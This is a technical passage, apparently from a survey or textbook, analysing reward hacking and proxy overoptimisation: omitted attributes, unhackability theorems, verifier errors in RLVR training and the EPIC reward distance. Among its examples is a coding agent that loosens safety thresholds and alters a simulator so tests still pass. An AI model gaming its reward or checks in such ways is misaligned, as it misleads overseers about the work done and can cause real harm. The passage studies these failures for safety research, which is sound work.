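| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves throughout, but true utility rises to a maximum and then falls below its starting value. An attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so at the start a unit of budget adds seven times as much utility when allocated to revenue as to diversity. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all the sensitivities are equal, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) the ratio is reversed. The trade worsens sharply near the end, where the final 1% of proxy utility accounts for almost a third of true utility's fall from its peak.

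The final regret is 5.9 on a range from 0 to 20, so the normalised regret is 0.29. This is overoptimisation, but the loss is bounded because the lower bounds are 0 and the true utility cannot become negative. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the true utility eventually falls below its starting point whichever pair of attributes the proxy mentions. But the result changes with the number of attributes. If the proxy is the sum of the attributes it mentions, optimisation from (1, 1, 7, 7) ends with a true utility of 10 when the proxy mentions one attribute, 14.1 when it mentions two, and 17.3 when it mentions three. With only one attribute missing, the designers end up better off than they were at the start.

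### When an omission does no harm

Neth gives a case in which leaving an attribute out is harmless. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Moving a unit of budget from x to y loses 1 unit of true utility and gains 2, so driving x to its lower bound maximises true utility, whatever that bound is. The proxy (1, 0, 0) in the running example is harmless for the same reason. In both cases the sensitivities are constant, and the proxy includes the attribute with the highest sensitivity.

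Other omissions are harmless because the attributes do not compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget constraint, every attribute competes with every other once the budget is spent. Suppose instead that a shop's sales x can exceed its customers' trust y by at most 1, and that trust can be at most 5. An agent that maximises sales ends at x = 6 and y = 5, so trust reaches its maximum even though the proxy omits it. The proof of Theorem 1 fails here because lowering y does not allow x to rise.

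The model also assumes that people always want more of every attribute. Redefining an attribute can often satisfy this assumption, for example by measuring cleanliness instead of pollution. This doesn't work for something people want in moderation, such as the temperature of a room. Theorem 1 still applies to such an attribute if it draws on the budget, but whether its lower bound is bad depends on the case.

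Neth objects most strongly to the assumption about very low bounds. In the example with happiness and beauty, compactness holds and the bound on y is 0. Optimising x from (3, 3) reduces the true utility from 6 to 4.25, but optimising it from (2, 2) raises the true utility from 4 to 4.25, so compactness alone does not imply that proxy optimisation makes things worse. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a floor. Neth considers this implausible, since overoptimisation can surely occur even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For instance, applying an S-shaped function to x + y gives the utility a floor and a ceiling but leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The agent still ends up in the wrong corner, although compactness now fails. Theorem 2 still holds as a result about unbounded loss, but these objections show that it is a poor general test for harm.

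Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that in every truly optimal state at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the state the agent converges to is not truly optimal, so the regret is positive. The second, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the present state. Optimising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing. For example, suppose a university department maximises its number of publications. If the papers lose all significance, the department's research is worse than before, no matter how many papers it publishes.

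Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. The recommender example doesn't satisfy it, because a state with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, which is better than the initial 16. Yet optimising the proxy still reduces utility to 14.1. The outcome is harmful whenever every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their lower bounds is worse than the initial state. A designer can check a real proxy by asking whether things would improve if everything it includes were as good as possible and everything it omits were as bad as possible.

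Neth also distinguishes two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the regret of the proxy optimum, 5.9 in the recommender example, and actual proxy loss is the fall in true utility from the starting point, 1.9. If designers could find and maximise the true utility while losing less utility in the process than the ideal proxy loss, that would be better than optimising the proxy.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

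Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies assume compactness and that U is concave, C is convex and both are smooth. The simplest remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything the proxy omits. The designer sets the proxy utility equal to the true utility with the omitted attributes frozen at their initial values. The two utilities are then equal in every state the agent can reach, so raising the proxy utility also raises the true utility.

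This prevents overoptimisation, but it may also prevent improvement. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being both stay at 7, which uses 98 of the 100 budget units. Revenue and engagement are already as high as the remaining 2 units allow, so the utility stays at 16. If the proxy included revenue and diversity instead, the agent could lower diversity to 5 and raise revenue to 5, which would increase the utility to 18.

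The remedy requires an agent that can leave a large set of attributes unchanged, even though some of them are unknown. Researchers working on impact minimisation try to achieve this by penalising changes to the overall state of the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do robustly. The designer must also know how the attributes included in the proxy trade off against each other.

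### Updating the proxy

The other remedy lets the designer replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the agent raises a mentioned attribute by a tiny amount ε and lowers an omitted one by 1/ε, so the designer's safest choice is to switch the agent off immediately. The running example has a similar problem under the proxy (1, 0, 0), where moving from action 2 to action 3 keeps the proxy return at zero but lowers the true return by 2. The normalised worst-case regret is therefore 2/3, even though maximising the proxy also maximises the true return.

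Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it never changes attributes more than its proxy gain requires. This rules out destruction such as the move to action 3. An efficient agent still lowers omitted attributes, but it uses all the resources this frees to raise the attributes in the proxy. By Theorem 3, if the J highest sensitivities are strictly higher than the rest, the designer should choose those J attributes and set the proxy equal to the true utility with all other attributes held fixed. Within some region around the current state, every efficient move that raises this proxy also raises the true utility, because it shifts resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more.

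The designer can repeat this, updating the proxy each time before the state leaves the region. The agent must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with the updates. The guarantee also stops holding when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before the state reaches the optimum. At (3, 3, 3, 8.54), for example, the first three attributes of the recommender tie, so no two of them are strictly the most sensitive, and the utility is only 17.5.

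Combining the two remedies removes this limit. At each update, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the agent holds the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to a true optimum. In the recommender example, two rounds are enough if each continues until the proxy stops improving. The first round trades diversity for revenue and reaches (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. The second trades well-being for engagement and reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20.

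Neth objects that a designer who could do all this would have little reason to use a proxy, since it requires measuring every attribute eventually and knowing how the true utility responds to each in order to calculate sensitivities. Neth more modestly suggests optimising only while the true utility seems to be rising, a form of early stopping. This requires less knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee reaching the optimum, or even improving on the start. In practice it can also be hard to tell whether things are getting worse, especially if the effects are delayed or might have other causes.

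### Proxies that value everything, but imperfectly

A proxy that includes every attribute may still weigh them wrongly, for instance by simply adding up attributes that deserve different weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what they call tradeoff proxies, which increase with every attribute that people value but may trade them off at different rates from the true reward.

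Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the feasible states form a bounded set, unlimited optimisation of some tradeoff proxy brings the true utility down to η or less exactly when some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. This condition is necessary because a tradeoff proxy always has its maximum on the frontier, since anywhere else the agent could raise one attribute without lowering another. To show that it is also sufficient, Cross and colleagues take any state on the frontier and construct an increasing function that has its only maximum there.

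In the running example, the frontier consists of the mixtures of actions 1 and 2. Its worst point is the policy that always takes action 2, which has a true return of 2. Fully optimising a proxy that gives both actions a higher reward than action 3 therefore loses at most 1 unit of true reward per step. The usual proxy, (2, 3, 0), loses exactly 1 unit per step.

The worst points on the recommender's frontier spend the whole budget on one attribute and have a utility of 10. The following proxy increases in all four attributes and is nevertheless highest at (10, 0, 0, 0):

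revenue + (engagement² + diversity² + well-being²)/40.

It leaves nothing out, yet its optimum is worse than that of the earlier proxy, which ignored two attributes completely.

Giving attributes the wrong weights can lose much less utility than leaving them out. A proxy that counts revenue and engagement twice as heavily as diversity and well-being leads to a utility of 19.0, compared with the best possible 20. A weight ten times too high on the first two gives 15.5. The recommender's frontier is curved, so a small error in the weights shifts the optimum only slightly. In the running example the frontier is straight, so the optimum jumps from action 1 to action 2 as soon as the proxy gives action 2 the higher weight. Cross and colleagues also stress that the outcome depends heavily on the shape of the feasible set. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals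 served and customer satisfaction. Under some proxies for this tradeoff, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

A proxy that includes every attribute offers some protection, because the agent at least ends on the frontier. Such a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if the feasible set contains a state that is lower than each other state in some attribute and higher in another. Cross and colleagues call such sets possible but not very natural. The recommender's feasible set has no such state, because (0, 0, 0, 0) is lower than every other state.

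The same paper has two results that don't use attributes and assume only that the proxy usually agrees with the true values. The first covers finitely many states with values between 0 and 1. If no state has a perfect true value of 1, and the states are not all equally good, a single wrong value can lead to the worst possible outcome, because the proxy can give 1 to the worst state and be correct everywhere else. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches, and so four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. A proxy that is right about the other three settings can still rank the crash first. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and a proxy could be right about more than 99.9% of them and still have this fault. If some states are perfect, a proxy generally has to be wrong about all of those too to have this effect, so the designers can tolerate more disagreement.

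The second result, for continuous worlds, has a stronger conclusion. Some continuous proxy passes the test and leads to the worst state, however small the tolerated error and however rarely the proxy may exceed it. The proof adds a narrow spike to the true value function at its lowest point. The spike hardly affects the average error, but optimising the proxy leads to it. This is why the earlier 2ε/(1−γ) bound had to use the largest error on any transition.

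These theorems show that bad proxies exist but do not establish how often training produces them. Cross and colleagues admit that their spiked function is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce, which the paper does not give.

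### How much information a safe proxy needs

A designer who discovers a missing attribute can usually add it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that this process is unlikely to keep up with a very capable agent. In one example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could change the reward to rule out either trick, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

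The paper turns this into a lower bound on the number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) · D.

Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between two coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the minimum true reward that the designer regards as safe. The second's is roughly the true reward from optimising a proxy chosen with no information about what people want. If these are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least D/p, or about 2.3 million, bits. Roughly, D grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes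 the proxy has to identify before one of them is likely to be attainable.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a very strong assumption, and far from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where a few attributes determine the value of every state. The paper relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups that share the same reward, so p then refers to reaching any outcome in a group. The paper argues that p could remain tiny, but only for deterministic environments in which either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. A large and varied group would normally be much easier to reach than any single outcome in it, so far fewer bits would be needed.

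A proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent does not optimise it too hard. The paper proves that, for any positive limit on the number of bits, some proxy within the limit improves on the best uninformed policies when the agent stays close enough to them. The proof requires only that policies that look equally good without information sometimes differ in true value.

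## When a proxy can never reverse the true ordering

A proxy that omits part of the true reward is usually not equivalent to it, because the proxy gives the same return to policies that differ only in the omitted part. It might still be safe to optimise if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, because then any change of policy that raises the proxy return cannot lower the true return.

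Skalse and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of permitted policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₀(π) > J₀(π′) and J₁(π) < J₁(π′).

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so two rewards can be unhackable even if one ties policies that the other separates. Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, and so is any pair in which one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every permitted policy the same return. A trivial proxy gives the agent no guidance, however. Whether a proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent or trivial depends on which policies the agent may use.

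### Forgetting a room

In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean out of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. It has eight policies, one for each possible set of rooms, and its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. The true reward is 1 for each room, written (1, 1, 1).

If the designer forgets the kitchen, the proxy is (1, 1, 0), and the pair is unhackable. Any change that raises the proxy return raises it by at least 1, and skipping the kitchen lowers the true return by at most 1, so the true return cannot fall. If the designer also forgets the bedroom, the proxy is (1, 0, 0), and the pair is hackable. Cleaning only the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning only the other two rooms (1 versus 0), but a lower true return (1 versus 2).

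A proxy can also include every room but ignore how much they differ in value. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy counts rooms. This pair is unhackable because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. If the true reward is (1, 1.5, 3), the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together, so the pair is hackable.

The paper's rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters less in total than any one thing the proxy includes. This rule can fail when the included rewards differ. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.8 for the kitchen, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, so by the rule omitting it is harmless. But the proxy ranks the bedroom alone above the attic and kitchen together, by 1.5 to 1, while their true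 returns are 1.5 and 1.8. A safe version of the rule requires the omitted total to be no larger than the smallest gap between two different proxy returns. Then a higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return. In this example the omitted total is 0.8 and the smallest gap is only 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that no simple rule covers every case and that a designer may have to compare every pair of room sets. Twenty rooms give about a million sets and half a trillion pairs.

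They also define a stricter relation, called simplification. A proxy simplifies the true reward if it keeps every tie, never reverses a strict ranking, and turns at least one strict ranking into a tie. Counting rooms simplifies (1, 1.5, 2). The proxy (1, 1, 0) does not simplify (1, 1, 1), although the pair is unhackable, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen when their true rewards are equal.

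A designer can't always drop one distinction between policies without dropping others. Suppose the robot's designer wants the proxy to ignore the attic only when the other two rooms are clean. The proxy must then give the same reward for cleaning all three rooms as for cleaning all but the attic. This forces the attic's reward to zero, so the proxy always ignores the attic. If the eight policies are the corners of a cube, this simplification flattens the cube into a square.

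### Over all policies, only equivalence is left

For ordinary functions of one number, it is easy to find a coarser version that doesn't reverse the original ordering. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the paper, Skalse compares tanh(x), which rises everywhere, with ReLU(x), which is zero for negative x and equal to x otherwise. ReLU ties all the negative numbers but never ranks two numbers in the opposite order to tanh.

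A proxy that never reverses the true order of two states can still reverse the order of two policies. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line, with a bell-shaped true reward and a proxy that is 1 near the peak and 0 elsewhere. Suppose three neighbouring positions have true rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1, and the agent is at the middle one. If it moves to one of its neighbours at random and stays there, its average true reward rises from 0.3 to 0.35, but its average proxy reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

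The running example shows the same thing more simply. The true reward is (3, 2, 0) as before, and the proxy is (1, 1, 0), which gives actions 1 and 2 the same reward. Over the three pure actions, the pair is unhackable and the proxy is a simplification. Allowing mixtures makes the pair hackable. A mixture that takes action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 3 with probability 0.2 has a lower proxy return than action 2 (0.8 against 1) but a higher true return (2.4 against 2).

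Action 2 is two thirds of the way from the worst action to the best under the true reward, but all the way up under the proxy. Any mixture of actions 1 and 3 that gives action 1 a probability between 2/3 and 1 lies between those two positions, so it beats action 2 on the true reward and loses to it on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for agents with memory, which can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. For such agents, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they place every policy at the same fraction of the way from worst to best, which makes the rewards equivalent.

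Their Theorem 1 applies to any permitted set of ordinary policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. Two unhackable rewards on such a set are equivalent unless one of them is trivial.

The proof moves from policies to occupancy measures, in which return is linear. Among policies that take every action with positive probability, different policies have different occupancy measures, and an open set of policies corresponds to an open set inside the polytope. Let r₀ and r₁ be the components of the two rewards parallel to the polytope, the only ones that affect the ranking. If r₀ or r₁ is zero, that reward is trivial. Otherwise let θ be the angle between them, and consider a small step in the direction

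v = r₀/|r₀| − r₁/|r₁|.

Per unit of v, this step changes the true return by |r₀|(1 − cos θ) and the proxy return by −|r₁|(1 − cos θ). Unless θ is zero, the true return rises and the proxy return falls. A small enough step from a policy in the open subset stays inside it, so the policies at the start and end of the step are both permitted, and the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. If θ is zero, r₁ is a positive multiple of r₀, and the two rewards rank all policies identically, including those outside the open subset.

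In the running example, removing the perpendicular component means subtracting the average reward. This gives (4/3, 1/3, −5/3) for the true reward and (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) for the proxy (1, 1, 0). The angle between them is about 19 degrees, and any angle above zero makes the pair hackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem without assuming that return is linear. At any policy, either the two returns increase fastest in the same direction, or some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The paper shows that if the directions match throughout an open set of policies, the two returns rank all policies identically. This version also covers an agent that has the right reward but trains in an inaccurate simulator. The simulator and reality rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the simulator ranks all policies correctly or all policies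 are equally good in the simulator or in reality.

### Restricting the agent to sensible policies

Skalse and colleagues consider two ways to exclude policies that a competent learning algorithm would not produce, but neither rules out reversals. The first allows only policies whose proxy return is within ε of the best. The second allows only nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take some action with probability at least δ, for a δ below 1. Both sets still contain an open subset, because a policy well inside the limits can change slightly in any direction without breaking them. Skalse's summary adds that the same is true of the policies close to a given base policy.

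For the proxy (1, 1, 0), requiring near-optimality barely reduces the possible loss. If the proxy return must be at least 0.99, the agent can still take action 1 with probability 0.99 and action 3 with probability 0.01, for a true return of 2.97. Switching to action 2 then raises the proxy return from 0.99 to 1 but lowers the true return to 2.

By contrast, if the proxy is the usual (2, 3, 0) and its return must be within ε of its maximum of 3, no permitted move can lower the true return by more than 5ε/3, or about 0.017 when ε is 0.01. The pair is still hackable, but the theorem guarantees only that a reversal exists, not that it is large. All the permitted policies are also mediocre, with true returns close to 2.

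Reversals can also occur between nearly deterministic policies. For example, the policies (0.06, 0.91, 0.03) and (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) both choose action 2 more than 90% of the time. Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), moving from the first to the second raises the proxy return from 0.97 to 0.98 but lowers the true return from 2.00 to 1.98.

If the set of policies is infinite but has no open subset, a proxy may or may not reverse the true ordering. Suppose the proxy is (1, 0, 0) and the agent can choose action 1 or any mixture of actions 2 and 3. The proxy gives all those mixtures zero and action 1 the highest return, so it doesn't reverse the true ordering of any two policies. If the agent can instead choose action 2 or any mixture of actions 1 and 3, a mixture with a 10% chance of action 1 has a higher proxy return than action 2 (0.1 to 0) but a lower true return (0.3 to 2).

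### Finitely many policies

Theorem 2 is more encouraging for agents with only finitely many policies, such as the deterministic ones. For any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict ranking. The first pair of policies to change order must tie before it reverses. The reward at that point has created a tie but reversed no ranking, so it is the required proxy.

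In the running example, suppose the reward changes gradually from (3, 2, 0) to (2, 3, 0). Halfway, it is (2.5, 2.5, 0), which is equivalent to (1, 1, 0). Beyond that point, action 2 ranks above action 1.

The path must avoid trivial rewards, and the original theorem has a small gap at this step, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* repairs. If the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line, as they do whenever there are only two distinct policies, a single number determines the whole ranking. The only possible rankings are then the true one, its reverse and a tie between all policies, so no proxy of the required kind exists. The theorem holds when the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line.

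*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to a set of two policies, the proxy-optimal policy and a trusted reference policy. Unhackability then means only that if the proxy ranks the optimised policy strictly above the reference, the optimised policy's true reward is at least as high as the reference's.

Skalse and colleagues also used a computer to analyse a small environment with two states and two actions. Action 0 leads to state 0, action 1 leads to state 1, the agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. The four deterministic policies have 24 strict orderings, but a reward function can produce only 12 of them.

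The polytope is two-dimensional here, so the ranking of policies depends only on a direction in a plane. For each of the six pairs of policies, the directions that tie the pair form a line through the origin. These six lines cut the plane into 12 sectors, one for each realisable ordering. Each sector has two edges, so each ordering has exactly two non-trivial simplifications. In the running example, the three pure actions give three lines and six sectors, one for each of the six possible orderings. The true reward (3, 2, 0) lies in the sector with edges (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which are its only non-trivial simplifications, up to scaling and adding a constant.

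With more policies the picture is harder to draw, and Theorem 3 gives a procedure to test whether a non-trivial simplification exists:

1. Group the policies that have equal true returns.
2. In each group, subtract one policy's occupancy measure from each of the others. Let d be the number of linearly independent vectors among all these differences.
3. Let D be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the occupancy measures. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if d ≤ D − 2.

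A simplification must preserve all ties, which rules out d of the D dimensions in which the reward could vary. One of the remaining dimensions only rescales the true reward. A simplification needs at least one more, so that the reward can rotate until a new pair ties.

The reward (3, 2, 0) has no ties among the three pure actions, so d = 0. Since D = 2, the test correctly shows that simplifications exist. If (1, 1, 0) were the true reward, the tie between actions 1 and 2 would make d = 1, and the test would show that none exist. This is also correct, because adding any tie would make all three actions equal. The printed theorem defines D as the number of linearly independent occupancy measures, which is 3 here and gives the wrong answer for (1, 1, 0). The proof instead uses the dimension of the flat space.

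The test also applies to the cleaning robot, with the cube's corners in place of occupancy measures. For the true reward (1, 1, 1), D is 3 and d is 2, so no reward that adds up over rooms can simplify it. The true reward (1, 1.5, 2) has no ties, so a reward of this kind can simplify it.

Skalse's summary calls the finite result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", since such a proxy can be almost the same as the true reward on the chosen policies. Constructing the proxy this way also requires knowing the true reward. The guarantee fails once the agent randomises, which many training methods make it do to explore.

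### Unhackable does not mean no regret

Optimising an unhackable proxy can still lose true reward if the proxy ties actions whose true rewards differ. Over the three pure actions, the proxy (1, 1, 0) gives actions 1 and 2 the same highest reward. An agent that settles on action 2 is optimal under the proxy but loses 1 unit of true reward per step.

The table compares hackability with the normalised worst-case regret, which counts every move that does not lower the proxy return. The true reward is (3, 2, 0) throughout.

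| Proxy reward | Hackable, pure actions | Worst-case regret, pure actions | Hackable, mixing allowed | Worst-case regret, mixing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 4, 0) | no | 0 | yes | 2/9 |
| (1, 1, 0) | no | 1/3 | yes | 1/3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | no | 2/3 | yes | 2/3 |
| (2, 3, 0) | yes | 1/3 | yes | 5/9 |
| (3, 0, 2) | yes | 2/3 | yes | 8/9 |
| (1, 1, 1) | no | 1 | no | 1 |

Over the pure actions, the unhackable proxy (1, 0, 0) permits a larger loss than the hackable proxy (2, 3, 0), because it ties actions 2 and 3, which differ by 2 in true reward. The constant proxy is unhackable whether or not the agent can mix actions, and it permits the largest loss. If the agent can mix, (1, 1, 0) becomes hackable, but its worst-case regret stays the same.

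How much the ties matter depends on the training method. A proxy that ties two policies gives the agent no incentive to choose one over the other, even if one is worse. A designer who relies on unhackability therefore needs some other reason to expect the agent to choose well among tied policies.

### Is the definition too strict?

Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable once the agent can randomise, so a designer learns very little from finding that a particular proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", mostly because of what it ignores.

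The definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with low proxy return and high true return, which optimisation is unlikely to find. In the paper's example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. More importantly, I think, the paper adds that simple policies of this kind could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy, before further optimisation lowers the true return.

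The definition also leaves out how likely a reversal is and how much true reward it loses. A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who built proxies by hand and found hacking in five of nine settings.

They defend the definition by arguing that nobody can predict which policies an optimiser will find. In one case they cite, better optimisation led a simulated cheetah to cartwheel instead of run, and its score exceeded earlier ones by so much that it broke the simulator. The definition would also be no weaker if it covered only training runs in which the proxy return always rises, because a single step from the policy with the lower proxy return in a reversed pair to the other is already such a run.

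The paper concludes from the theorem that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to people's broader values, and that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first half of that quotation is well supported, since a reward estimated from data will hardly ever match the true ordering exactly. The second half does not follow without some estimate of how much true reward is lost. In the running example, the proxy (3.01, 2, 0) is hackable, but its worst-case regret is less than 0.01. The paper more reasonably advises using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

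### Allowing small reversals

Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the true returns of the two policies differ by more than some tolerance. When the agent can mix actions and the proxy is not trivial, the smallest tolerance at which no reversal counts equals the worst-case regret, because shifting a little probability turns any tie in proxy return into a strict gain. For the proxies (9, 4, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0), the tolerances are 2/3, 1 and 5/3 per step. They also suggest counting how many policies the proxy misorders, but a count ignores the size of the loss. Over the pure actions, (2, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 2) each reverse one pair out of three, but the losses in true reward are 1 and 2 respectively.

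*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a tolerance for inaccurate simulators. It counts a reversal only if both returns change by more than ε, in opposite directions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces for any state and action. No such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

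With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. For small δ, the horizon grows roughly as √(ε/δ), so planning ten times as far requires a simulator about a hundred times as accurate.

The same proof works for rewards. If two rewards differ by at most ε on every transition, any policy's true and proxy returns differ by at most ε/(1−γ), as in the earlier bound. If a move between two policies lowers the true return and raises the proxy return, each by more than κ, the two policies' gaps between true and proxy return must total more than 2κ. This is possible only if κ is smaller than ε/(1−γ). For the usual proxy, (2, 3, 0), the limit is 1 per step, and the move from action 1 to action 2 reaches it. With two rewards, however, the tolerance κ depends on the proxy's scale. The largest reversal that lowers the true return and raises the proxy return by the same amount is 0.25 for (1, 1, 0)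 and 0.97 for (100, 100, 0), although the two proxies are equivalent.

### Reversals that training actually finds

Another way to relax the definition is to consider only the reversals that occur during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes what is possible from what training finds. It defines the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any policy in a permitted class, and treats this as a measure of how much overrating the class allows, not a prediction of what a particular optimiser will find.

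Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the path for language models that train on automated checks, such as tests for code. The check, or verifier, gives a reward of 1 to every correct response and to some incorrect ones. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The proxy return is p and the true return is p(1 − q). The paper models training as gradient flow, a continuous climb in the steepest direction, along which p never falls. Training then passes through a reversed pair of policies if and only if, at some moment,

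p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises.

Moya and colleagues also show what makes q grow. Errors contribute to the reward signal in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so a large share tends to reinforce itself. A second effect can add to the first or oppose it, depending on whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses.

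The running example fits this model, with action 1 as the correct response, action 2 as the accepted error and action 3 as the rejected response, so the verifier's reward is (1, 1, 0). Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per action, and each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Then q grows exactly when q > 1/2. Unlimited training from the policy (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), where q is 0.56, leads to action 2 and lowers the true return under (3, 2, 0) from 2.2 to 2. Unlimited training from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), where q is 0.44, leads to action 1 and raises the true return from 2.3 to 3. The proxy and its hackable pairs are the same in both cases.

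Even when a proxy has the right optimum, training on it can stall or lower the true return along the way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts proxy errors by their effect on training and finds that giving a bad output a mediocre proxy reward can be harmful. If the bad output starts out more likely than the best one, and its proxy reward is above the policy's current average, training can stall near it. The proxy (3, 0, 2) gives action 3 such a reward. Starting from (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the average proxy reward is 1.1, so gradient flow at first shifts probability towards action 3 as well as action 1. The true return therefore falls from its initial 1.3, even though the proxy's optimum, action 1, is also truly optimal.

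## Measuring the distance between rewards without knowing the environment

Almost every imperfect proxy reverses the true order of some pair of policies, so a designer needs to know how far the proxy is from the true reward, but may not know the environment in which the policy will run. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance for this situation, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Scaling or shaping a reward does not change its EPIC distance to other rewards, and the definition does not involve the transition function τ or the initial states.

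EPIC is a pseudometric, so the distance between two rewards is the same in both directions, and going through a third reward never makes it shorter. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can be zero for two different rewards, as it should be when they are equivalent.

### How to calculate the EPIC distance

The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a distribution D_S over states, a distribution D_A over actions, and a coverage distribution D over transitions (s, a, s′). The simplest choice is to make all three uniform.
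2. Canonicalise both rewards. Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action comes from D_A and the next state from D_S, and let m be the average of M over D_S. The canonical reward is C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm.
3. Draw transitions from D and calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), known as the Pearson distance.

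Canonicalising is itself a form of potential shaping, with M as the potential, plus a constant. It gives the same result for any two rewards that differ only by shaping. To see why, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward and let φ be the average of Φ over D_S. The four terms of the canonical reward change as follows:

- R(s, a, s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- γM(s′) changes by γ²φ − γΦ(s′).
- −M(s) changes by Φ(s) − γφ.
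- −γm changes by γφ − γ²φ.

These changes add up to zero. The last line relies on drawing states and next states from the same distribution, so that Φ has the same average over both.

The correlation does not depend on the scale of either reward, so multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the distance either. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

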